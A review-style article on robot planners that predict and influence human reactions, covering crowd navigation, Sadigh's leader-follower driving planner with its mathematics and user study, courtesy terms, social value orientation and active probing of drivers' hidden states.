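# Robots that model how people react to them, and use it to influence people

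## Robots that expect people to react

A robot that moves among people must predict what they will do. Most robots make this prediction first and then plan around it. Some instead take into account how people will react to the robot's own movements, and choose movements partly for the reactions they expect. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this influence. Many of their examples involve self-driving cars, but the same methods also control drones, wheeled robots that cross crowded rooms, and robot arms that hand objects to people.

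A self-driving car may need to change lanes on a highway when a human driver in the next lane has left no gap. One kind of planner treats the driver's car as a moving obstacle. It predicts that the car will continue on its present course whatever the self-driving car does, and looks for a path that stays clear of it. No such path exists, so the self-driving car stays in its lane. Another kind of planner makes a separate forecast for each action the self-driving car might take. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, the driver keeps going at the same speed. If it starts to edge over the line, the driver will probably brake, which opens a gap.

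Sadigh (2020) points out in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that human drivers change lanes this way all the time. She adds that the autonomous driving industry usually treats people as disturbances, like moving obstacles. Dragan (2017) writes in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that this approach leads to cars that never get to merge and cars that get stuck at four-way stops.

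### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied the extreme case, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner rates every path as unsafe. The robot then stops or takes unnecessary detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

The most obvious possible cause is poor forecasting. A simple forecaster assumes that each pedestrian keeps walking at the same velocity, give or take some random acceleration, so its uncertainty about the pedestrian's position grows the further ahead it predicts. In a crowd, the possible positions soon cover the whole floor. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, call this the uncertainty explosion. Several groups tried to stop it by modeling individual pedestrians more precisely or by capping the uncertainty in the calculation.

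*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that planning around people's paths cannot work in a dense crowd, even if the robot knows every pedestrian's exact path for the whole trip. The cost of a robot path is its length plus penalties for running into any of the pedestrians' paths. The floor has a fixed area and each extra pedestrian takes up more of it, so the cost of the best remaining path rises as the crowd grows, until no free path remains. Uncertainty makes the problem worse because it spreads each pedestrian over more of the floor. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to send the robot all the way around them, even if they would have let it through. In one run in a dining hall at Caltech, the robot hit a wall on such a detour.

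People get through crowds because they make room for each other, and the forecasts left this out. Trautman instead used a single probability model over everyone's paths, including the robot's. It multiplies the separate forecasts together, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two parties come too close. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination. He also considered a simpler fix, forecasting the crowd's movements given the robot's path, but rejected it. A robot that assumes everyone will give way in effect assumes that it controls the crowd, and he expected such a robot to be "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". Most influence planners also forecast people's movements given the robot's plan. Whether they deserve the same criticism depends on how well they estimate people's willingness to give way.

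Trautman tested the cooperative model in the dining hall at lunchtime, over 488 runs. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reproduces the safety figures. A planner with no model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the full cooperative planner. But all the planners consistently failed above about 0.8 people per square metre. Trautman's thesis rates the cooperative planner as comparable to human remote operators at densities near one person per square metre. This is hard to reconcile with the pages that Trautman and Patel reproduce, which report that the human operators did better at every density.

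A robot that always yields can also freeze, even if its forecasts are good, because pedestrians learn that they can step in front of it whenever they like. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) address this with a model based on the game of chicken. The vehicle becomes more likely to yield as the two parties get closer, but always keeps some small chance of not yielding, so that stepping out carries a risk. They tested this on a real vehicle with 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts. The model best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour when a clash was only as bad for them as losing three seconds, whereas anyone would consider being hit by a car far worse than that. Soni and Fox suggest that people were guarding their personal space as well as avoiding a collision. The set-up may also explain some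 of the result, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second with a human holding a stop switch, and the participants behind all three emergency stops admitted that they had been deliberately testing the operator.

### The planning problem

A few terms are needed to describe what these robots compute. The **state** is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the position, speed and heading of both cars. An **action** is what the robot or the person controls at each moment, which here is steering and acceleration. The current state and both parties' actions determine the next state. A **reward function** gives each state a numerical score. A robot car's reward function might add points for distance covered and subtract them for getting too close to another car, with weights that set the trade-off between speed and safety. The **planning horizon** is how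 far ahead the planner adds up these scores. Many robots carry out only the beginning of a plan, check what has changed and plan again, which engineers call receding horizon control.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, argue that existing work on influence mostly solves versions of one problem. Write s for the starting state, a_R for the robot's sequence of actions up to the horizon, and R_R for the robot's total reward. The robot picks the a_R that maximises

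R_R(s, a_R, g(s, a_R))

where g is the human model, the rule that takes the robot's planned actions and returns what the person will do in answer. The robot's actions enter twice. They have a direct effect on the reward, and they have another effect by way of the person. A planner that treats people as obstacles drops the a_R inside g, so that the predicted human actions stay the same whatever the robot does. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) uses the label "predict then plan" for this older approach.

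Such a robot can make drivers brake without being programmed to do so. Suppose a completed merge is worth 10 points, waiting is worth 0 and a collision is worth −100. If g predicts that the driver will keep going regardless, merging scores −100 and the car waits. If g predicts a 95% chance that the driver will brake, merging scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the car merges. The break-even chance is just under 91%. If the driver really brakes only 80% of the time, the expected score of merging is −12, although a real car can pull back halfway, which makes a wrong prediction less harmful than this example suggests. Because the decision depends on g, most of the research is about where g comes from and what happens when it is wrong.

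A driver's response is hard to predict partly because it depends on things no sensor picks up, such as attention, hurry and driving style. Each of these is a **hidden state**. The robot can hold a **belief** about a hidden state, which is a probability for each possible value, and update it with Bayes' rule as the person acts. Suppose the robot car starts with a 50% probability that the driver is paying attention. Attentive drivers slow down 80% of the time when a car signals, and distracted ones 20% of the time. If the driver slows down, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 80%.

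A partially observable Markov decision process, or **POMDP**, is the standard model for choosing actions over time when part of the state is hidden. The planner works with beliefs about the hidden part, so an action can be worthwhile for its reward or for what the robot learns from it. Sagheb and colleagues use a closely related model in which the robot observes both parties' positions and movements, and only the person's strategy is hidden. They can solve it exactly for small problems but use approximations for realistic ones.

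### Where the human model comes from

Designers often assume that the person, too, has a reward function and acts to maximise it. If each side also reasons about the other's reasoning, the encounter becomes a game. Dragan gives three objections to having the robot solve that game. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two reward functions differ, the game has many equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own), so the robot would not know which one the person had in mind. Third, people do not make everyday decisions by solving such games.

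Her group worked with simpler models. The simplest assumes that the person wants exactly what the robot wants and will carry out the human half of the best joint plan. People depart from that plan almost at once, but the model is still useful if the robot keeps replanning. In an online study, 234 participants solved route-finding puzzles with a robot, and the teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each move than when it stuck to its original plan. A more realistic model keeps the shared goal but assumes that people look only one step ahead. Someone who takes a mug from a robot arm will grab it in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their wrist awkwardly to put it on the shelf. An arm that plans with this model holds out the mug so that the comfortable grip also works well for placing it on the shelf.

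In traffic, the robot and the human driver want different things. In 2016, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley built a driving planner in which the robot leads and the person follows. They assumed that the driver takes the robot's plan as given and makes a **best response** to it, the choice that scores highest on the driver's own reward function.

In other human models, a person's behaviour depends less on what they want than on a hidden trait, such as an aggressive or defensive driving style, which may change in response to the robot. A robot using such a model can try to change the trait, whereas a best-response planner tries to influence the next few seconds of driving.

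A robot can also learn g from recordings without assuming any motive. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, use a neural network that predicts the paths of all the vehicles in a scene, one short step at a time. To find out how traffic would respond to a plan, they replace the network's prediction for the robot car with the planned movement at each step, and the network continues the other vehicles' paths from there. Running the network for every possible plan would take too long, so they assume that drivers respond to the intention behind a movement, such as an early or slow merge, and hardly at all to its exact shape. One run can then serve a whole family of similar plans. Any model like this may mistake correlation for cause. Drivers often merge because the car behind has already started to make room, and a network could easily learn from this that merging makes people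 give way.

In practice the approaches overlap. For instance, the reward function in a best-response model usually also comes from data, through **inverse reinforcement learning**, which estimates the reward function that would explain a person's recorded behaviour.

### What counts as influence

Sagheb and colleagues define influence by comparing policies, where a policy is a rule that turns everything observed so far into the next action. The robot has an initial policy and the person has a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

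1. The robot's expected total reward is higher than under its initial policy.
2. The person follows a different policy from the baseline when interacting with it.

In one example, a human driver is speeding in the left lane, and a robot car's objective is to keep that driver at a safe speed. The robot car moves into the left lane, and the driver slows down and starts to drive defensively.

Read strictly, the two conditions don't quite capture influence. They don't require the robot to gain because the person changed, so they would include a robot that found a quicker route and happened to unsettle a pedestrian on the way. They also seem to exclude a driver whose fixed policy is to brake for merging cars, since only the driver's action changes. The paper's informal description, in which the robot shifts the person's behaviour in a way that helps the robot with its task, handles both cases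 better. This kind of influence is possible only when each side's results depend on what the other does and the person is willing to adjust.

Both versions of the definition apply whether the person gains or loses, whether or not they notice, and whether or not they agreed to anything. The arm that spares somebody's wrist is influential, and so is the car in one of the paper's own driving experiments, which lost more reward the faster the human driver went, while the driver earned points for getting down the road. Sagheb and colleagues sometimes write "manipulate" for what such robots do, apparently without meaning that it is wrong, and the definition was not designed to settle that question.

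They also separate influence by action from influence by design. Influence by design comes from features such as a robot's appearance, its posture, the gender it presents or how much it reveals about its own workings, all of which can make people more willing to cooperate. Its voice would count too. Designers settle most of these features in advance. Influence by action comes from what the robot does during the encounter, such as when it edges over a line or how it holds out a mug. The planning formula covers influence by action, since a_R is a sequence of movements that the robot can reconsider from moment to moment.

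### From prediction to influence

Robots began to move among the public in the late 1990s, when RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn and its successor MINERVA did the same at the Smithsonian. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), the robots in nearly every study of navigation around people before 2010 predicted first and acted afterwards. The work on freezing robots added cooperation to get a robot through a crowd. The 2016 Berkeley planner went further by optimising the other driver's response. Later researchers modelled people's hidden traits, and then how people get used to a robot over repeated encounters. *CARE* (2026), a paper on robots that carry loads under a person's guidance, treats it as established that people may move differently depending on what the robot does, and cites several methods that predict people's movements from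 the robot's plans.

Forecasting how other drivers will react has been slow to improve driving. nuPlan is a widely used benchmark that tests planners in simulations built from real driving logs. Distelzweig and colleagues report that, among planners that reason about other road users, the strongest on nuPlan still assume that everyone continues at constant velocity, and that reactive forecasts had not made planners drive better. They attribute this to engineering problems: networks that learn prediction and planning together do both worse, recorded driving consists mostly of staying in lane, and many planners can only choose from a fixed set of paths. Their own system avoids these problems and, by their account, sets a new best score on nuPlan, with the largest gains in scenes where other drivers' reactions matter most. The result, from September 2026, comes entirely from simulation, where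 the other drivers are also software.

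## Planning around a driver's predicted reaction

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Berkeley driving planner in which the robot car acts first and the human driver responds. Several later planners build on it. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the mathematics and the results of a test with human drivers.

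### The driver's reward function

The planner works in a simple driving simulator. Four numbers describe each car: its coordinates x and y, its heading ψ and its speed v. Whoever controls the car sets the steering u₁ and the acceleration u₂, and the four numbers then change at these rates, where μ stands for friction:

dx/dt = v cos ψ,  dy/dt = v sin ψ,  dψ/dt = v u₁,  dv/dt = u₂ − μv

For the same steering, a car turns faster at higher speed, and it slows down without throttle. The planner assumes that it knows both cars' positions and speeds exactly, and that the same controls at the same speed always have the same effect. These assumptions are fairly reasonable over an encounter of a few seconds. Predicting how the driver will steer, accelerate and brake is the hard part.

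In Sadigh's model, the driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of five features. The first two depend on how close the driver's car is to the edge of the road and to the middle of its lane. The third is the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, and the fourth measures whether the car points along the road. The fifth is a bell-shaped collision penalty around the robot car, stretched along that car's direction of travel so that the penalty is larger five metres behind it than five metres to the side.

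The designers choose the features, and inverse reinforcement learning supplies the weights. The version used here, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that drivers tend to choose paths with high reward but don't always choose the best one. Write u_R for the robot car's controls over the planning horizon (the a_R of the planning formula above), u_H for the driver's controls, s for the state of both cars and R_H for the driver's total reward. For a given set of weights w, the probability that the driver chooses u_H is

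P(u_H | s, w) = exp(R_H(s, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(s, u_R, ũ_H)) dũ_H

A path whose reward is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The denominator of that probability is an integral over every path the driver could have taken, which no computer can evaluate directly. The usual shortcut assumes that each recorded path was better than the paths very close to it, and approximates the reward around it with a quadratic curve. The integral then has a known solution.

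The weights come from Sadigh's recordings of one person driving in the simulator among robot cars that followed fixed routes and never reacted to anyone. Sadigh acknowledges that drivers differ, and in later work the robot car estimates each driver's style on the road.

Sadigh's fitted model also gives every path some probability, but her planner considers only the most likely one. In the merging example above, merging became a bad choice when the chance of braking dropped from 95% to 80%. A planner that considers only the most likely response would merge in both cases. Sadigh lists predicting the driver probabilistically among the next steps.

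### Searching for the best plan

The planner has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

u_H*(s, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(s, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(s, u_R, u_H*(s, u_R))

The first line is the driver's best response, and it takes the place of the human model g. To score even one candidate plan, the planner must first work out the driver's best response to it. Trying out thousands of plans this way would take too long, so the planner starts from one plan and repeatedly improves it. For this it needs the gradient, which shows how the robot car's reward changes with each small change in its plan. By the chain rule,

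dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H*/du_R)

The second term is the plan's effect through the driver's response. A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle leaves this term out. Most of the derivatives are easy to calculate because R_R is a known formula. The exception is du_H*/du_R, the change in the driver's best response when the plan changes, because u_H* is the result of a search and has no formula to differentiate.

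Sadigh and her co-authors get around this with a method called implicit differentiation. At the best response, the driver can't gain anything from a small change in steering or braking, so the slope of the driver's reward is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H (s, u_R, u_H*(s, u_R)) = 0

This is true for every plan u_R. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as u_R changes, and its derivative with respect to u_R is zero too:

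(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(du_H*/du_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

Solving for the unknown piece gives

du_H*/du_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

The first bracket measures how steeply the driver's reward falls on either side of the best response. If it falls steeply, doing anything else would lose the driver a lot of reward, so the driver hardly reacts to a change in the robot car's plan. The second bracket measures how much such a change alters the driver's incentive to steer or brake. With two controls per car and N time steps, each bracket is a 2N-by-2N table of numbers.

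The formula works only if the driver's reward function is smooth and peaks inside the range of actions the driver can take. The second condition fails when the driver is already braking as hard as possible. The gradient also describes only small adjustments, so it can show that a driver would brake slightly harder, but not that the same driver would soon prefer to swerve into another lane. The search method, the standard L-BFGS algorithm, is local too, so it may settle on a decent plan and miss a much better one. In exchange, the planner runs at close to real-time speed.

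The robot car replans after every step, so if the driver hasn't braked as predicted, the next plan starts from the driver's actual position. But the planner still uses the same reward function for the driver, so it may keep predicting that the driver will brake.

An invented example with one number for each side shows what the second term of the gradient does. The robot car nudges towards the driver's lane by an amount r, and the driver brakes by an amount h. Their rewards are

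R_H = −(h − 0.8r)²  and  R_R = 2h − r²

The robot car gains points when the driver brakes and loses points for nudging. If its planner ignores the driver's reaction, it treats h as fixed, so nudging can only lower the score. The planner therefore picks r = 0, the driver doesn't brake, and the robot car scores 0.

If the planner does account for the reaction, it computes the driver's best response as h = 0.8r. The general formula gives the same result, because the second derivative of R_H in h is −2 and the cross derivative is 1.6, so −(1.6)/(−2) = 0.8. Substituting h = 0.8r into the robot car's reward gives 1.6r − r², which is highest at r = 0.8. The driver then brakes by 0.64 and the robot car scores 0.64. That score depends on the driver model being right. If the driver brakes by only 0.2r, the same nudge scores −0.32, which is worse than doing nothing.

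### What the robot car did to drivers

Sadigh compared two reward functions for the robot car to test whether the planner could produce a particular effect on a driver. The first resembled the driver's own and favoured driving fast without collisions. The second also rewarded the robot car when the human driver did something specific, such as slow down. She did not specify how the robot car should cause this.

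On a highway, the robot car pulled in front of the driver to make the driver brake. In another test, it started ahead of the driver in the same lane and blocked two lanes to get the driver to move into the third. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly, and the driver went first.

The planner does not represent signals or politeness, although the last manoeuvre looks polite and Zgonnikov describes it as a way for the car to signal that it is yielding. Reversing presumably scored well because it put more distance between the cars, which lowered the collision penalty that the driver would expect for going ahead.

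Sadigh tested the planner with ten people who had each held a driving licence for at least two years. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals while watching the road from above on a screen. The table compares their driving with and without the added term.

| Aim of the added term | What the robot car did | What the drivers did | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
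| Driver moves left, or in another version right | Blocked two lanes | Moved to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses the junction first | Backed up | Went first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The effects are all clear and very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is stronger because the weights came from one person's driving and still predicted which way ten others would move, although their speeds and positions did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. The evidence is still narrow, because the many measurements come from only ten people, who faced no physical danger and met one robot car at a time. Drivers who meet the same manoeuvre repeatedly may also stop giving way to it.

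In these tests, the robot car's reward function explicitly rewarded a change in the driver's behavior. The planner can also influence people when its only goal is to reach a destination. Sadigh and colleagues report that it merges in front of a driver to reach its goal faster, and *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) found it more efficient than a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. This case matters more in practice because companies are far more likely to want a car that arrives on time than one designed to slow other people down.

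### Who leads and who follows

The planner assumes that the driver knows what the robot car is about to do, though real drivers don't. Sadigh arrives at this assumption in stages, starting from a game in which the car and the driver each have their own reward function and neither knows the other's. Dragan's objections to solving such games apply here, and Sadigh adds that no known method can solve this one when steering and acceleration vary continuously.

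So Sadigh assumes that the driver does something easier, which is to extrapolate the robot car's path over the next moments from how it has been moving, and make a best response to that. The robot car would then need to work out what the driver is extrapolating. To avoid this too, she assumes that the driver's guess is correct, reasoning that people can guess well over such a short horizon. This is plausible when the car drifts steadily towards a lane marking, but much less so when it swerves suddenly, because the driver's extrapolation would be wrong during the moments that matter. She also says that the model would certainly not work well in adversarial situations.

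The assumption makes the robot car the leader and the driver the follower, and the robot car benefits from leading. In the nudging example, suppose instead that both choose at the same time. Whatever braking the robot car expects, it does best with r = 0, and the driver's best response to r = 0 is not to brake. This is the only equilibrium, and the robot car scores 0, as it did when its planner ignored the driver's reaction. The whole gain of 0.64 therefore comes from committing to the nudge before the driver chooses.

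On a road, however, nobody assigns the robot car the role of leader. A human driver may also creep forward and expect the other car to stop, and if both plan as leaders, both keep going.

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) gives the driver more influence. Its planner has two levels. The upper level solves a game between the two cars over a long horizon, using a simplified description of how they move and letting both sides keep reacting to each other. This estimates how good each situation is for each side in the long run. The lower level plans the next short stretch with realistic car movements, taking into account the long-run value of the situation in which that stretch ends.

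The extra long-run value matters for overtaking because a planner that looks only a moment ahead accounts for the drawbacks of pulling out from behind a slow car but not the benefit of having passed it. The method also allows for drivers who sometimes make inferior choices. According to the paper, the resulting driving was richer, safer and more effective than that of existing techniques.

Other researchers have kept the game but questioned the idea that every driver is equally selfish. They borrow a measure from social psychology, social value orientation, which expresses as an angle how much a person values someone else's reward compared with their own:

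total reward = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward

At 0° the driver is purely selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. Suppose that a driver loses 2 points by letting a car in and the other car gains 3. The driver will brake if their angle is above about 34°, so a driver at 45° lets the car in and one at 0° doesn't. The robot car estimates the angle from how the driver has behaved so far and uses it to predict the driver's next moves. The estimate also helps at an intersection with several vehicles, where one driver may be ready to wait and another may not.

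An estimate like this improves the prediction, but it doesn't determine how the robot car should treat the driver. A robot car designed to put its own progress first could use the estimate to find the drivers who are easiest to cut off.

### Do these planners make cars aggressive?

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) argue that planners of this kind tend to make cars aggressive. Designers usually give a robot car a selfish reward function, which counts only its own safety, speed and driving quality. This did not matter while robot cars just predicted people's movements and stayed out of the way. Once a car can predict that others will give way, the same reward function leads it to cut people off or inch forward at intersections to go first. Sun and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, but they don't want cars to do it all the time.

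In the nudging example, the driver can always get back to a score of 0 by braking the right amount, so the problem doesn't appear. Suppose the driver also loses r points to annoyance and lost time when nudged, so that R_H = −(h − 0.8r)² − r. The extra loss doesn't depend on how the driver brakes, so the driver's best response is the same as before and the robot car still picks r = 0.8. The robot car gains 0.64 and the driver loses 0.8. Even though the robot car's model of the driver is perfectly accurate, their combined score is 0.16 lower than if the robot car had stayed in its lane.

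Sun and colleagues' answer is to penalise the robot car for inconvenience it causes. They write their planner in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The courtesy term compares what the driver's cost will be under the robot car's plan with what it would have been in some alternative situation:

courtesy term = max{0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative}

The planner multiplies this by a weight λ and adds it to the robot car's own cost. In the nudging example, if the alternative is a road without the robot car, the best nudge becomes r = 0.8 − λ/2, so the robot car nudges less as λ grows and stops nudging at λ = 1.6.

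In their simulations, a robot car tried to merge in front of a human driver. The selfish version left a small gap and made the driver brake. With a larger λ, the robot car left a larger gap, and at the highest setting the driver could keep the same speed. When the driver started out slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. When turning left, a courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the oncoming driver had passed, whereas a selfish one turned at once.

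The courtesy term compares the robot car's behavior with an alternative, and the paper considers three: the robot car is absent, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it keeps doing what it was doing. The choice of alternative made no difference in the lane-change and left-turn simulations, but it did when the driver wanted to turn right while the robot car came from the left, going straight. Under the first two alternatives, the driver would have turned immediately, so the courteous robot car slowed down and let the driver go. Under the third, the robot car went first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway and going first caused no additional inconvenience.

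The choice of baseline therefore determines who is entitled to the road, as right-of-way rules normally do. A car whose courtesy is measured against its own previous behaviour can count as courteous even if it was already driving aggressively towards someone.

Sun and colleagues could have added the driver's cost to the robot car's. They decided against it because the robot car would then be penalized for costs it hadn't caused, which might make it too cautious. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a cost that the robot car can't affect is the same for every plan and doesn't change which plan has the lowest total cost. The alternative cost is also fixed at each planning step, so subtracting it doesn't by itself change which plan the robot car chooses.

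The floor at zero can change which plan the robot car chooses, because the car gets no credit for making the driver better off than in the alternative. The paper justifies the floor with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. But if the alternative is a robot car that does everything it can to help the driver, no plan can leave the driver better off, so the floor has no effect. That version of courtesy chooses exactly the same plans as adding the driver's cost with weight λ.

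The other reply to the objection is to add the two rewards together and have the robot car plan for the joint reward. The car then merges only if it gains more than the driver loses. In the extended nudging example, the joint reward after the driver's best response is 0.6r − r². The best nudge is r = 0.3, at which the robot car gains 0.39 and the driver loses 0.3.

Some planners predict that the driver, like the robot car, will maximise the joint reward, as in the simplest of the human models described earlier. Their plans may then depend on help that the driver doesn't give. The nudging example avoids this problem because its driver maximises only their own reward, while the robot car takes both into account.

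Both replies require someone to choose how much weight the driver's reward gets relative to the robot car's, because the two functions have no natural common unit. Sun and colleagues call this weight λ and say it is difficult to set. It could be learned from human drivers, but they point out that this reveals how people drive, which may not be how a robot car should drive. They suggest setting λ higher than a human driver would, particularly when the car has no passengers.

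They did try learning it, to find out whether people are courteous. They took 153 left lane changes from video recordings of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and fitted one cost function with a courtesy term and one without to 100 of them. On the other 53, the version with the courtesy term came closer to the drivers' actual paths and to the gaps they left for the driver behind. Neither version had been fitted to those 53, so the improvement can't come merely from having one more number to adjust. It is less certain that the term measures courtesy, because a driver who leaves a large gap may be afraid of getting hit from behind. Both versions had a feature for distance to surrounding cars, which should have accounted for some of this fear, but perhaps not all of it.

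Courtesy to one driver can also inconvenience another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane, so the robot car had to use an oncoming driver's lane to get past, while another car followed behind it. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, and with a high enough λ the robot car backed up to block the car behind it until the oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues call this behavior truly collaborative but doubt it would be practical on a real road.

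### From two cars to traffic

Sadigh's thesis leaves open how to plan when several human drivers react to each other as well as to the robot car. In her 2020 overview, Sadigh argues that influence between individual cars also substantially affects the traffic system, and cites *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, a 2018 paper by Lazar and colleagues. The paper starts from the fact that robot cars can follow each other closely in a group, called a platoon. The amount of road space this saves depends on the order of the cars.

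Suppose half the cars on a road are robots. A robot car can follow another robot car at a distance of half a second, and all other pairs need two seconds. If robot and human drivers alternate, every gap is two seconds and a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour. If the robot cars instead drive together in one long platoon, the average gap falls to about 1.25 seconds, and this change in order alone raises the lane's capacity to about 2,880 cars an hour.

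Robot cars can't put themselves in that order if human drivers are in the way. Lazar and colleagues therefore plan interactions between neighbouring cars to get people to move, and show the reordering in simulation. Here the robot car's reward function serves everyone on the road, including many drivers who never encounter the car. The driver who has to change lanes may still lose a little time so that others can save some, and a courtesy term calculated for that driver alone might not permit this.

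*The Green Choice* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2019) considers a ride-hailing service with robot cars that uses prices to influence traffic. The service offers its customers several routes at different prices, and some will accept a slower route if it is cheap enough. Human drivers outside the service then take whichever route is quickest for them. The service learns from its customers' choices how they trade money against time, and sets prices that reduce overall delay. Like the 2016 planner, it predicts a response and plans around it, but its customers can see the offer and turn it down.

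By 2025, some leader-follower planners no longer assumed that the robot car always leads. In these planners, a driver may intend at first to go ahead of the robot car but become a follower when it moves assertively. The robot car predicts how its movements could cause this switch and prepares a separate plan for each way the driver might respond, including a plan for yielding if the driver insists on going first. This removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2016 planner, at least in a simulated intersection. A 2026 neural-network planner by Distelzweig and colleagues uses no reward function for the driver.

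Researchers have also studied how drivers feel about these encounters. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a robot car whose behaviour at intersections is based on data about how people negotiate when it isn't clear who should yield. In a virtual reality driving simulator, drivers had more positive experiences with this car than with one that always yielded or one that never did. Both of the other cars followed rigid rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether drivers would also prefer the adaptive car to one that plans around their reactions.

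## Acting in order to learn about a person

The 2016 driving planner used one reward function for every driver, but real drivers differ, and a robot car often can't tell them apart by watching. On an open highway, a driver who is watching the road and a driver who is looking at a phone may both stay in lane at a steady speed. The difference shows only when something calls for a reaction, such as the robot car edging over the lane marking. A robot can therefore learn faster by causing such events, which researchers call active information gathering or probing. While the robot car in the previous section tried to cause a particular reaction, such as braking, a robot that probes tries to cause any reaction that differs from one kind of person to another.

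A robot that only watches can also become confident in a wrong answer. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver following a robot car on a highway. Both cars started at 20 metres per second, and the driver's preferred speed was 25. After 50 seconds, a robot car that only watched estimated the preferred speed at 19.86, because a driver stuck behind a slower car cannot show that they want to go faster. A robot car that also probed estimated it at 23.56.

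### How much a probe is worth

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, extended the driving planner so that the robot car earns reward for learning. They measure its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief b over the hidden state φ:

H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An even belief between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. At each step, the robot car's reward is the fall in entropy plus its ordinary task reward, multiplied by a weight λ:

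r_R = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal

The robot car can't determine its next belief in advance, so it maximises the expected value. For each type of driver, it predicts that driver's best response to a candidate plan and works out the belief it would then have. It weights the results by each type's current probability.

Suppose the robot car assigns equal probability to a driver being attentive or distracted. If it nudges towards the driver's lane, attentive drivers brake with probability 0.9 and distracted ones with probability 0.2, so the overall chance of braking is 0.55. By Bayes' rule, braking raises the belief in "attentive" to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, and no braking lowers it to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.68 if the driver brakes and to 0.50 if not. On average 0.60 bits remain, so the expected information gain is about 0.40 bits. If the robot car stays in its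 lane and both types of driver keep going, the belief stays at 0.5 and the gain is zero.

The weight λ determines whether gaining 0.40 bits justifies the nudge. If the nudge reduces the robot car's task reward by 2 points, it is worthwhile only when λ is below about 0.2. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment.

But reducing entropy is not always useful. In the merging example from the first section, a completed merge was worth 10 points and a collision −100. If attentive drivers brake for a merging car 90% of the time, merging scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 even when the robot car is certain that the driver is attentive. The car should therefore wait whatever the nudge reveals, but the formula still rewards the nudge. An exact solution of the POMDP would value information only for how much it improves decisions. Sadigh and colleagues used entropy because they could not compute that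 solution, and they claim only that their method estimates the hidden state better.

Wang and colleagues' planner looks for the action that would most change the robot car's belief about the driver, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a driver's reaction shifts the belief from 80% "attentive" to 80% "distracted", the entropy does not change, but the divergence is 0.28 bits. In their simulation, the robot car started by treating 30 possible values of the driver's preferred speed as equally likely, and alternated five seconds of probing with five seconds of watching. It then used its estimate of the preferred speed to influence the driver. If the estimate was above 23 metres per second, the robot car slowed down to block the driver, who moved to the inner lane.

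### Attentive and distracted drivers

To model the two types of driver, Sadigh and colleagues fitted a reward function in the same way as for the earlier planner, then adjusted it by hand so that the distracted driver puts less weight on avoiding collisions. In the three situations they tested, the robot car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it on a highway, braked in front of a driver behind it on a highway, or inched forward at an intersection. They compared it with a robot car that optimised only for avoiding collisions and updated its belief from whatever the driver did. With simulated drivers, that car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa, and the probing car had the more accurate belief in every situation.

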